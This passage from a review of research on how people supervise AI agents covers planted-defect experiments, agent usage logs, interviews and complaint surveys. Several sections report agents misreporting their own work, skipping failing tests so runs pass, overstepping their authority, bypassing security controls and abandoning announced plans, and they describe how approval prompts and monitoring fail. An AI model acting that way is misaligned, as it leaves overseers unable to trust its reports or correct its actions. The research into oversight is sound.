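Each participant received six tasks in two rounds of three. Each round had one task where the agent's code was correct, one where it had a silent defect, and one where it had a visible failure. Code with a silent defect passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Code with a visible failure failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. The three kinds of task came in the same order in both rounds. Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done.

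Participants readily identified visible failures. They resolved far fewer of the silent defects, 10 of 36 in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second (one result is missing). After 79 percent of the tasks in which they left a silent defect in place, they still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In the first round, participants' average confidence was 4.30 on the silent-defect tasks they got right and 4.12 on those they got wrong. Confidence barely fell in the second round, even though participants had just seen their results. A user's confidence therefore seems to be almost useless as a sign that the work is correct.

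Participants' sense of how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than how sure they were that the work was right. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher for the one they resolved. Ratings were not comparable between people, since some people gave higher ratings in general. A user could still learn something by asking whether they checked as carefully as they usually do, instead of whether they are sure the work is right.

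The researchers also recorded eye movements, heart rate, typing and mouse use to look for signs of good checking. Eye movements and heart rate were not reliable signs. Participants who resolved a defect spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who did not (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8). They also spent a larger share of that time not typing, when they may have been reading or thinking. Software that measures attention by clicks and keystrokes could easily classify the best checkers as idle.

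### Where the checks broke down

Participants checked more than they had to in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues followed each attempt to the point where it stopped.

| Where the attempt ended | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
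| Produced evidence of the defect but did not understand it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

One task was to calculate what each member of a club owed from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code treated refunds as cancellations, so it ignored them instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the example from the brief nor asking the agent to check its code necessarily revealed the mistake. A test with a canceled charge would have given the right answer. To find the mistake by testing, a participant had to try a charge of, say, $50 followed by a refund of $50, and realize that a balance of $50 was wrong. Someone who understood the code could also have found the mistake by reading it.

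Many participants never tried a particular case. Some asked the agent to handle special cases or to write tests, which they then ran. This can work only if the user understands what the tests cover. One participant noticed that the supplied example did not mix upper-case and lower-case letters, although the requirements said capitalization should not matter. The code failed when the participant tried mixing them.

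In the table, participants resolved the defect in 39 percent of cases and noticed it in 45 percent, which includes four cases in which they saw the defect but failed to fix it. Someone who hands work to an assistant may only need to notice the problem, since the assistant or another person can fix it.

The improvement in the second round is encouraging, but its cause is uncertain. Participants were no more likely to make extra checks than in the first round. The number who tested something specific to the task rose from 18 of 36 to 22 of 35, which could easily be chance. The clearest change was that more of the people who produced evidence of the defect understood what it meant, 19 of 20 compared with 11 of 15 in the first round.

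Practice may have helped participants, but the results they saw between rounds may have helped too. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks but failed one, said the result "made me think there might be a trap in the questions." Users of a real assistant seldom learn about the silent errors they missed, so the experiment doesn't show that people get better at noticing such errors through experience alone.

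### What the better checkers knew

People who knew more about programming caught more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 16.7 percent of them, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent. The individual figures are rough because there were only six beginners, who resolved two defects in total, and seven advanced programmers, who resolved eight. The trend is statistically significant, but only narrowly (p = 0.041). The less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident.

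People who often delegated long tasks to AI agents were not measurably more thorough or more successful than others. This fits the view that knowledge of the subject matters more than familiarity with AI, but it is not a fair test of whether knowing an assistant's habits helps. The researchers had planted the defects, so they did not reflect any habits of the agent that participants could have learned elsewhere.

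The particular defect mattered at least as much as the person. Only 11 or 12 people faced each one, but the differences are large.

| Task | Silent defect | Defects resolved | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Refunds ignored | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
| Merging duplicate tags | Upper and lower case treated as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Waiting list | A member's earliest request overlooked | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
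| Equipment status | First reading kept instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Class attendance | Members dropped from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Room schedule | Back-to-back classes merged into one | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

Billing may have been easiest because everyone who has returned a purchase knows what a refund should do. Few people already know what to expect from a program when one class ends at the same minute the next begins. This is a guess based on only six defects, but it suggests that everyday experience helps users notice some of an assistant's mistakes. It also means that the overall rate of 39 percent depends as much on which defects the researchers chose as on people's ability to check.

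### After a visible failure

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several described letting things through and realizing it only when something turned out to be wrong. One said that a citation of a nonexistent article had "snapped me out of it." Others deliberately checked less because the task was unimportant or they were short of time. The researchers wanted to know whether a visible failure makes people check the agent's next piece of work more carefully, and how long any effect lasts.

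Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1 percent) when a single correct task came in between. If this difference is real, one success is enough to undo most of the benefit of having just seen a failure. The complacency experiments of the 1990s are broadly consistent with this, since people stayed more alert when their automation's reliability kept changing than when it was constant.

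However, the evidence for such a rapid decline is weak. The 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 tasks from only six. In a test that accounts for this, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance is 4.6 percent, just under the usual 5 percent threshold. The two groups also faced a different mix of tasks, which matters because some defects were nine times as easy to catch as others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for each task's average difficulty, but they estimated that difficulty from the same small experiment.

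The published numbers are also inconsistent by one resolved defect. The two groups together resolved 13 of 35 defects, or 37 percent, but the paper reports 40 percent for all silent defects that came after a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35. If the extra resolved defect belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18 percent. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

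They found no overall benefit from having seen a visible failure. Participants resolved 38.9 percent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round, and about the same share of those that came after it. But half of the "before" tasks were in the second round, when everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first, which makes the comparison less clear. A longer experiment could vary the number of correct tasks between the visible failure and the next silent defect. For now, it would be unwise to rely on an assistant's obvious mistakes to keep its user alert for weeks.

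Participants in this experiment also had advantages that a delegating user lacks. They had read the requirements a few minutes earlier and worked on one short function at a time. Two thirds of the agent's first attempts were wrong, far more than most people would tolerate from an assistant at home. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort. People might therefore check more when their own money is involved, but if they delegate fully, they might not look at the work at all.

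### Taking part in the plan

The programmers became involved only after the agent had written the code. In other designs, the agent first proposes a plan, which the user can change before anything happens. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems in which people and agents share the work and do better than agents alone, though its own experiments are about how to display an agent's steps. Better results do not necessarily mean that users have become better at noticing mistakes.

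In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied how user involvement in an AI agent's planning and execution affected results and trust calibration, which means trusting the agent when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong. They had 248 people use an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, including booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent first drew up a plan and then carried it out step by step.

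The agents worked well when the plan was good and users helped carry it out where necessary. But a plan that only looked plausible easily led people to misplace their trust, so involving users in planning did not guarantee that their trust was well calibrated.

Checking an agent's plan can catch only some mistakes, because the plan shows only what the agent intends to do. Suppose the household's assistant proposes to collect quotes from five insurers, compare them with the current policy and accept the cheapest suitable one. Most people would approve this plan, which would look the same even if the assistant counted a policy without flood cover as suitable. Only a user who already worried about floods would think to add a line about flood cover.

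Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, distinguished preventing mistakes from correcting them. Computer-use agents operate websites and programs as a person would, by clicking and typing. Forty-eight participants supervised such an agent on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely they involved the person.

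The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions users faced more reliably than it affected whether they corrected them. The agent took fewer problematic actions with plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve users' success in stepping in as much once a problematic action was visible. Participants did not rate any one strategy best on every measure.

In the inspection formula, this resembles a lower error rate with little change in the chance that a check catches an error. In the earlier example, halving the number of errors would cut the daily loss of a user who catches half of them from 19 minutes to about 13. But a user who sees fewer mistakes after adopting a plan may wrongly conclude that they have become a better supervisor, when they may be no better at dealing with the mistakes that remain.

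The study spread 48 people over four strategies, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement in users' ability to step in. The interviews and comments suggest that any improvement might be small because whether people intervened depended partly on which controls they had and partly on whether they could tell that a risky moment called for their judgment.

### What the checkers were missing

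The programmers had an occasion to check, because they had to hand over each task themselves. They also had the right expectation in writing, since the brief listed every requirement. But most of them lacked evidence. In 34 of the 43 tasks they left unresolved, they never produced a result that would have shown the defect. They could read the code and run it as often as they liked, but they had not turned the requirement into a specific case to try. In another five, they had the evidence but did not see that it conflicted with the brief.

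This suggests that users who write down what they want may still fail to notice a departure from it. A standing instruction to keep the flood cover helps a user check the renewal only if it prompts them to ask what the new policy would pay after a flood.

In the document benchmark, the comparison program always had the original file, which showed exactly what the result should be. Real users often have an earlier version too, and comparing the two can provide good evidence of mistakes when the assistant was supposed to change one paragraph. The comparison helps much less after the assistant has reorganized the whole document, because nearly everything has moved. Laban and colleagues found that models had the most trouble with this kind of edit, such as splitting, merging and sorting into categories. Large failures were also rare, so a user who had checked the first few edits would have had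 little basis for knowing when to check again.

A user who had negotiated the payment terms in one of the silently altered business documents would know what the draft should say, so they could spot the change by reading it. They would mainly need an occasion to do so.

Approving a plan gives users an occasion to check the agent's work and may prompt them to state what they expect, but it comes before there is any evidence of the outcome. The computer-use agents provided evidence while they worked, and participants could step in, but some apparently missed the moment to check because the risky step looked like all the others.

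## Usage records, surveys and interviews from users of AI agents

Researchers have examined usage records, complaints and interviews to learn how people supervise agents outside experiments. Nearly all of this evidence comes from software development.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Almost half of command-line users have written a rule that approves certain commands in advance. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python or JavaScript program, which in practice is almost the same as allowing everything.

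Anthropic suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex. That may well be true, but a high approval rate doesn't prove it, because most real prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. Suppose a user ought to refuse one request in a hundred. Someone who reads every request carefully would approve 99 percent of them, only one point less than someone who approves everything unread. An approval rate of 97 percent would mean that users refuse too often. To detect inattention, we need to know how many of the bad requests people approve. Anthropic measured this separately in a controlled trial with a planted dangerous command.

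The contrast with plans shows that users don't approve everything. But they may reject a plan that contains no mistake because they want something different. Plans are probably also easier to judge. A householder can object to "switch to the cheapest policy" but will find little to object to in a request to submit a form on the insurer's website.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to emphasize the weaknesses of manual approval. In August 2026, it made this "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, also citing a comparison of harm in real sessions. On October 22, it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Many users will therefore no longer get regular prompts that give them an occasion to look at what the agent is doing.

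### Supervision after hundreds of sessions

As people gain experience with agents, they give them more freedom. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and next stopping.

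Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. It says the higher interruption rate may reflect active monitoring. However, the rate could rise even if people watched no more closely than before, because those who switch off approval prompts have to interrupt to make objections they could previously have made at the prompt. The people who reached 750 sessions had also liked the agent enough to keep using it, and disappointed users may have stopped before then.

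The reasons for interrupting also provide little evidence about silent errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent). Another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can see without checking the work. In other cases, users already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements.

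On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches. Such questions give users a chance to think about what they want, but Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be asking at the right moments.

These users also did not hand over a whole area of work for months. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so they usually saw a result almost at once.

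A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026. On average, users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of those about how to do it. An AI classifier rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. The agent took about 12 actions per prompt from users rated as experts and five per prompt from novices, so people who knew more delegated more with each instruction.

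Knowledge seemed to help most when something went wrong. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached a verified success 15 percent of the time and novices 4 percent. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19 percent of their troubled sessions, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. Across all sessions, most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate, which suggests that a working knowledge of the subject may be enough for many users.

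Part of this result may be circular, because the classifier judged expertise partly by whether users corrected the agent. The definition of success is a larger problem for studying silent errors. A "verified" success needed evidence such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation. Code with a serious defect can have all three, so a session in which the user missed the defect could count as a success.

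### What developers say they check

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. They rarely watched an agent work, and most never chose to read its reasoning. Some noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. These findings make it less likely that frequent interruptions reflect close monitoring, although the interviews took place in summer 2025, before most of the sessions that Anthropic analyzed.

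The developers put in most of their effort before the agent started and after it finished. Beforehand they set limits, wrote standing instructions, revised the plan and split the job into small pieces. Afterwards they reviewed the result, and Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts the developers used.

One developer treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, reading it and then looking at the end result. "I don't care what it does in between," the developer said. This is risky because agents often depart from their plans. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that coding agents abandoned about 28 percent of the steps they had announced, and that their final reports mentioned only about one action in eleven.

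Developers also took passing tests as proof that code was correct, though several pointed out that this depends on the quality of the tests. In the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, all the code with silent defects had passed such tests. As a third shortcut, developers skimmed summaries, file lists or function names for anything odd. Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but probably not a wrong amount inside a necessary function.

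The fourth shortcut was to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." They had read every line, but could judge only whether the code looked right. Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the answer more if they agreed. This helps if the agents make different mistakes, but if they make the same one, their agreement is as misleading as the agreement between the Royal Majesty's two position estimates.

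The developers used these shortcuts more for some work than for other work. One read and approved every line of serious software because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. It makes sense to check more where a mistake would do more harm, as in the inspection formula. But the developer who made the prototypes found that even a small change, such as a new font size, took a long time in code that an agent had written.

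Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. They also described their own habits, which may be less thorough than they reported.

### Failures that users remember

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) examined 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and found 4,367 in which users complained that an agent had carried out delegated work in a way they had not expected. They sorted the 6,623 failures in these posts into 23 kinds and seven groups.

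| Group of failures | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor use of time and resources | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without making progress |
| Not following instructions or plans | 26.8% | It does something other than the plan the user approved |
| Misreporting | 17.3% | It reports updating a file that it did not change |
| Overstepping or misjudging its authority | 15.7% | It rewrites a text when asked only for advice |
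| Poor social behavior | 6.8% | It states a wrong answer with great confidence |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | It reveals customers' names |
| Gaming a check | 1.9% | It skips failing tests so that the run passes |

The shares do not measure how common each failure is. Mittal and colleagues left out tasks that an agent wasn't capable of doing, and people post mainly about experiences they find frustrating or unusual. When the researchers asked 73 experienced users which failures they had experienced, their answers were almost unrelated to the ranking on Reddit.

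Users also had trouble recalling failures without prompting. At the start of the study, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific delegation failure, and participants' accounts together covered 14 of the 23 kinds. After they read short scenarios, each of the 23 kinds was familiar from experience to at least one participant. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Someone who asks themselves only whether their assistant has made any mistakes may therefore overlook some that a more specific question would help them recall.

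Each participant also rated five of the 23 kinds of failure for severity and ease of noticing. Kinds rated more severe were generally rated harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between the two ratings across all kinds. The severe, hard-to-notice failures included bypassing security controls and taking consequential actions without asking.

These are opinions about scenarios, and only 14 to 17 people rated each kind. Participants may have rated a failure as more severe because it would be hard to notice, reasonably so, since hidden damage can continue for longer. The result doesn't show that people actually miss a larger share of the serious mistakes.

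People who reported encountering a kind of failure rated it about half a point easier to notice, on a five-point scale, than people who thought it plausible but had never encountered it. They also considered it less serious and were more willing to keep delegating. Experience may have taught them what to look for. But even if it hadn't, they would tend to rate failures as easier to notice, because anyone who missed a failure would report never having encountered it.

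Participants who had experienced a failure were more likely to propose clearer instructions or more checking, while those who had only imagined one were more likely to propose restricting the agent's permissions. One user had started reviewing the code changes instead of trusting the agent's summary. The researchers did not test whether any of these measures worked.

### Who corrects the agent

A session log records what the agent did and how the user replied, whereas a complaint on Reddit gives only the user's side. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analyzed 20,574 coding sessions from developers who had made their logs public. They used an AI model to identify 16,118 episodes of "misalignment," in which the agent departed from what the developer asked for or meant, and the developer objected.

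In about 90 percent of the episodes, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort or lost trust. Most of the rest caused damage that was easy to reverse. The log showed the resolution in 9 percent of all episodes. In 91.5 percent of these cases, the agent corrected the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.5 percent, and the agent corrected itself in 3 percent.

The analysis included an episode only if the developer had objected or corrected the agent, so it usually missed mistakes that the agent noticed and fixed first. Its figures therefore don't show that agents almost never catch their own mistakes. They do suggest that agents correct themselves more readily when a mistake is visible to them. Agents corrected themselves in about a fifth of resolved episodes with faulty commands, which often produce an error message.

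Agents inaccurately reported their own work in 23 percent of episodes. For example, an agent would say that an upload had succeeded, and the developer would reply that it had not. Between February 2025 and April 2026, misalignment became less frequent per message, but inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the remaining misalignment. This growth was not statistically significant within either code editors or command-line tools alone, so it is less certain than it appears in the combined data.

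### Mistakes missing from the records

Logs, posts and interviews all depend on somebody noticing a mistake. They also depend on that person mentioning it, since a developer may quietly fix a line of code without telling the agent. If an agent makes λ mistakes a week, the user notices a share d of them and mentions a share m of those, the record will contain

λ × d × m

mistakes a week. Suppose two people use equally good agents that make ten mistakes a week. One notices eight and mentions half of them, so four appear in the log. The other notices two and also mentions half, so only one appears. The less attentive user's agent then looks four times as reliable.

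Tang and colleagues note that their data omit misalignment that developers never raised in the log, so a change in the recorded rate is hard to interpret. The decline they found probably reflects better agents, but developers may also have been checking less. They recorded 0.132 misalignments per user message in code editors and 0.051 in command-line tools, where people tend to delegate broader tasks. The command-line rate may be lower partly because those people saw so little of the work.

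The problem is worst for silent errors such as the lost flood cover. The records can show that a kind of mistake occurs and how people respond once they know about it, but nobody can calculate a detection rate from them without also re-examining work that drew no complaints.

### Experts checking results that look right

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, gives examples of such re-examination from a computational biology laboratory, where a team tests whether AI agents can do ordinary laboratory tasks in a way that scientists would accept. Because the team's job is to evaluate agents, it probably checks their work more closely than a scientist who only wants a result. Passi also worked on the study of 17 developers.

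The team steers its agents with prompts. A minimal prompt contains the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one adds intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. The supervisor worried that a maximal prompt might give away the solution, and other scientists could not be expected to write out every detail. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt but cost more to run with the maximal one. Users who want to prevent mistakes with detailed instructions face a similar trade-off, and they can write such instructions only if they know the method.

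The team monitors an analysis by checking for signs that it still matches the animal. In one task, the agent had to work out from video data when a fruit fly's legs were on the ground and when they were swinging forward. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so one line should rise as the other falls, and anyone who knows this can spot a serious problem in seconds.

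The plot can look plausible even when the data is mislabeled. Python numbers the first item in a list 0 and MATLAB numbers it 1, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame without causing an error. Passi and Singh call checks like the team's real-time monitoring, although the team mostly examined its agents' outputs and logs after a run and did not watch the agents continuously.

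A team that reviewed an AI agent's steps on a finished task found a mistake that a check of the answer had missed. The agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the agent's numbers were close enough to the known answer to pass. With a less typical fly, the same shortcut would have given a wrong answer.

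## Tests of regular check-ins and occasional manual work

Most of the developers in those records decided for themselves when to look at an agent's work. Designers can also build an assistant that prompts users to stay involved. It can schedule check-ins, or have the user do part of the work by hand for a while to remember what normal work looks like. Someone can also plant known errors in the work, so that a user who keeps checking occasionally finds one.

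### Ten minutes of manual work

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether manual work reduces complacency. In a flight simulation like the one in the earlier complacency experiments, participants had to catch the failures of an automatic engine monitor during three 30-minute sessions.

The engine system ran automatically for everyone during the first session and the first ten minutes of the second, and all groups caught few of its failures. For the next ten minutes, everyone in one group took over the engine task, while in another group only the people whose detection had fallen short of a set standard did. The control groups kept the automation throughout. The engine task then became automatic again for those who had taken it over.

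Both groups with a manual period detected significantly more failures afterwards. The researchers followed them for about 40 minutes, through the last ten minutes of the second session and all of the third. Ten minutes of manual work therefore improved monitoring for at least that long, but nobody knows whether an evening spent handling insurance by hand would improve it for the next eight months.

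It is also unclear why the manual period helped. It may have refreshed people's knowledge of how the engine normally behaves, like the steering practice in Kessel and Wickens's experiment. It may also have reminded them how often something goes wrong. In a household, comparing two policies by hand would help refresh a user's knowledge of the exclusions, but it wouldn't show how often the assistant makes mistakes.

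Giving manual work only to the people who were doing badly saves the others some effort. The researchers could do this because they knew how many failures each person had missed. A household doesn't know how many mistakes its user has missed, so it would have to schedule the manual work at set times.

Johnson's *Teaming With Technology* (2025) combined 35 studies of systems that shift work between a person and a machine. Measures of safety, such as noticing critical events and recovering from failures, improved by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, enough to move an average person ahead of about 62 percent of the comparison group. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.55. Many of these systems also took work away from busy people instead of giving it back to idle ones. Shifts triggered by a person's performance had the smallest and least consistent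 effects. None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term.

Switching back and forth does not seem to do much harm in itself. In a 1991 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, 24 people without pilot training alternated between manual and automatic control every ten minutes. They performed no worse after resuming a task than before handing it over. People forget little in ten minutes, though, and a user who takes back the insurance after three years will probably be slow at first.

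### Meeting failures in training

Several experiments in Berlin examined whether people check an automated aid better if they experience its failures instead of only being warned about them.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 24 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, identified the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. In training, the aid worked perfectly for half of the students. For the other half, it missed two of the ten faults, and the researchers told these students afterwards how well they had detected the faults.

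The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent overlooked this fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced missed faults in training. When the aid missed another fault a little later, 22 percent of the warning-only group overlooked it, compared with 18 percent of the other group. The warning-only group had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training. But in the simulation a missed fault soon drives the readings out of range, whereas a household can lose its flood cover without noticing, and so learn nothing from the mistake.

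Training with missed alarms did not make the students less likely to follow wrong advice. At the end, the aid diagnosed a fault incorrectly, and 74 percent of the students carried out the wrong repair. The share was about the same in both groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training instead of missing alarms. Those participants later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look for faults more often while the aid was silent.

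A user who finds an unpaid bill in the first month may therefore watch payments closely but still accept any policy the assistant recommends. An introductory exercise would need an example of each kind of mistake, including a contract whose terms have become worse.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, tested how long the effect lasts. They gave 88 engineering students a similar aid, which gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session and all of them a wrong diagnosis at the end. Nine of the 44 students without an early failure accepted the final diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had experienced one.

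The benefit looks less durable when the students are divided by how long they had worked with the aid.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No early failure | Early failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (about half an hour) | 6 of 22 accepted it | 0 of 22 accepted it |
| 20 (about two hours) | 3 of 22 accepted it | 2 of 22 accepted it |

After two hours, the two groups differed by one person. Students who had seen an early failure still checked slightly more of the relevant readings (97 percent compared with 92), so the effect of that experience had not completely worn off. But these numbers are too small to show that it still prevented errors.

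Checking more readings also did not guarantee that people understood them. Five of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Four of those five seem not to have properly taken in what they saw. An assistant that records whether its user opened the new policy would count that as a completed check, even if the user had not taken it in.

### Planted threats at airports

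Airport security officers search X-ray images for bombs and weapons that almost never appear, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a stored image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the officer reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the officer has to examine the bag again without the planted image, because the bag could also contain a real threat.

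In *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Cormier and Fobes (1996) reasoned that people retain a skill better over long periods if they practice it in many short, spaced sessions, and that planted images turn an ordinary shift into such practice. They also expected irregular timing to work much better than a fixed rate. These were predictions made before the trial.

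Planted images are at least a useful measure of performance. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed four years of records from a European airport, covering about 1.2 million planted images and 728 officers. The system had added planted images to the X-rays of 2.9 percent of bags. Officers who caught more planted images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them.

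However, the study did not compare officers who saw planted images with officers who didn't, so it cannot show that planting images makes people better at finding threats.

Officers might also learn to recognize planted threats because some look artificial. A planted bomb can appear to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 officers search 600 images with planted threats. About one in six looked artificial, and threats that were badly aligned with the other objects were easier to find. The effect was small, and the researchers estimate that without the badly aligned images, officers at the airport would have missed 12.8 percent of planted threats instead of 11.7 percent.

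### Planting errors in someone's real affairs

A household could copy the method. Once a month, a separate program might change one line in the summary the user sees, for example by removing flood cover from the list of insured losses. After the user approves the summary or objects to it, the program would reveal the change and show the correct version. It should never alter the policy itself.

A user would learn their detection rate very slowly. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per officer give a minimally reliable score, provided the images are hard enough. Officers at the airport they studied saw more than 1,600 each on average over four years, but a user who gets one planted error a month would need more than eight years to reach 100. After ten months, a user who had caught seven of ten planted errors could have a true detection rate between about 35 and 93 percent.

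Planting fake mistakes also makes the assistant's reports less trustworthy. Suppose the assistant makes two serious mistakes a year and the program adds 12 fake ones. Six in every seven errors in the summaries would be fake, and a user who spots a missing exclusion may dismiss it as another test. Airports deal with this by making the officer look at the bag again. A household would need the same rule, but a user who had just passed a test might not bother to look again.

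If the planting goes wrong, it could do real damage. A user who believes a false summary might phone the insurer, buy a second policy or tell a spouse that the house has no flood cover. If the program crashes before it reveals the change, the household keeps a false record. The user should therefore agree to the method in advance, and the program should not plant anything that could prompt an urgent reaction.

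Even a careful program can plant only the errors that its designer has imagined. If the assistant plants them, they will probably be kinds it can already detect, while its most dangerous mistakes are the ones it can't. An occasional exercise with last year's documents would avoid most of the harm from planted errors and seems better for most households, though a user who knows it is an exercise will look harder than usual. Planting errors makes more sense in an office that processes thousands of similar invoices, where a tester can collect 100 results in a reasonable time.

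### Check-ins during an agent's work

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tested check-ins with users of AI agents. They first watched eight people use existing agents, and seven disliked being able to confirm the work only at the end. Checking every step was no better, and one participant said of it, "I'd rather do it myself."

The researchers then built a model that places check-ins to minimize the expected time for the whole task. It uses the time the user needs to check a step, the time to locate an error, the time the agent needs to redo a step, and the probability that each step is correct. Forty-eight people tried the resulting check-ins with simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game.

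Tasks took 229 seconds on average with check-ins and 265 seconds when people confirmed only at the end, a reduction of 13.5 percent. Check-ins reduced the time by about 29 percent when the agent made its mistake early and by about 2 percent when the mistake came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 percent when the mistake came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred having the check-ins.

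These results are about speed and preference, so they don't show whether check-ins help people notice more mistakes. Six of each person's seven tasks contained an error, so participants had every reason to look for one. The agents were also much less reliable than a household would accept. In the image task, each of the 12 steps took ten seconds and had a 91 percent chance of being right. The agent therefore had a 43 percent chance of making an error in the first six steps, and catching it halfway through could save a minute of wasted work, or about 26 seconds per task on average. If each step were right 99.9 percent of the time, the same check would save about a third of a second, which is less time than the check takes.

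A check-in with a reliable assistant will rarely save much rework, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents harm. Users may also misjudge which tasks need a check-in. Participants wanted few checks on shopping because it seemed trivial, although agents often failed at it.

Longer projects raise the question of what should trigger a check-in. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, an interview study from January 2026, Petridis, Liu and colleagues asked 16 professionals to describe a project of several months, once for a new colleague and once for an AI. The instructions for the AI were about twice as long. Several participants told the AI when to stop and report, because they expected it to "steamroll right ahead" otherwise. One asked for a daily account of what it had learned, where it was stuck and whether it had changed its mind. Another wanted to approve the search criteria before the AI began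 a literature search.

Petridis and colleagues propose that an assistant check in when it reaches a milestone or encounters an ambiguity, and that the user and assistant agree beforehand on when these check-ins should happen. The check-ins should be infrequent and take little effort. While it waits for an answer, the assistant could prepare the alternatives, such as two versions of a literature review that include different papers. The researchers have not built or tested any of this, and the participants' instructions never went to an actual AI.

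Check-ins at milestones seem safer for catching silent errors than check-ins triggered by ambiguity. An assistant that judges policies only by price will not treat a cheaper policy without flood cover as ambiguous, so it will not ask the user about it. It can still check in when a policy is about to expire, even if it hasn't recognized a problem. Preparing alternatives would also help, since a user who sees two policies side by side can notice what one of them lacks.

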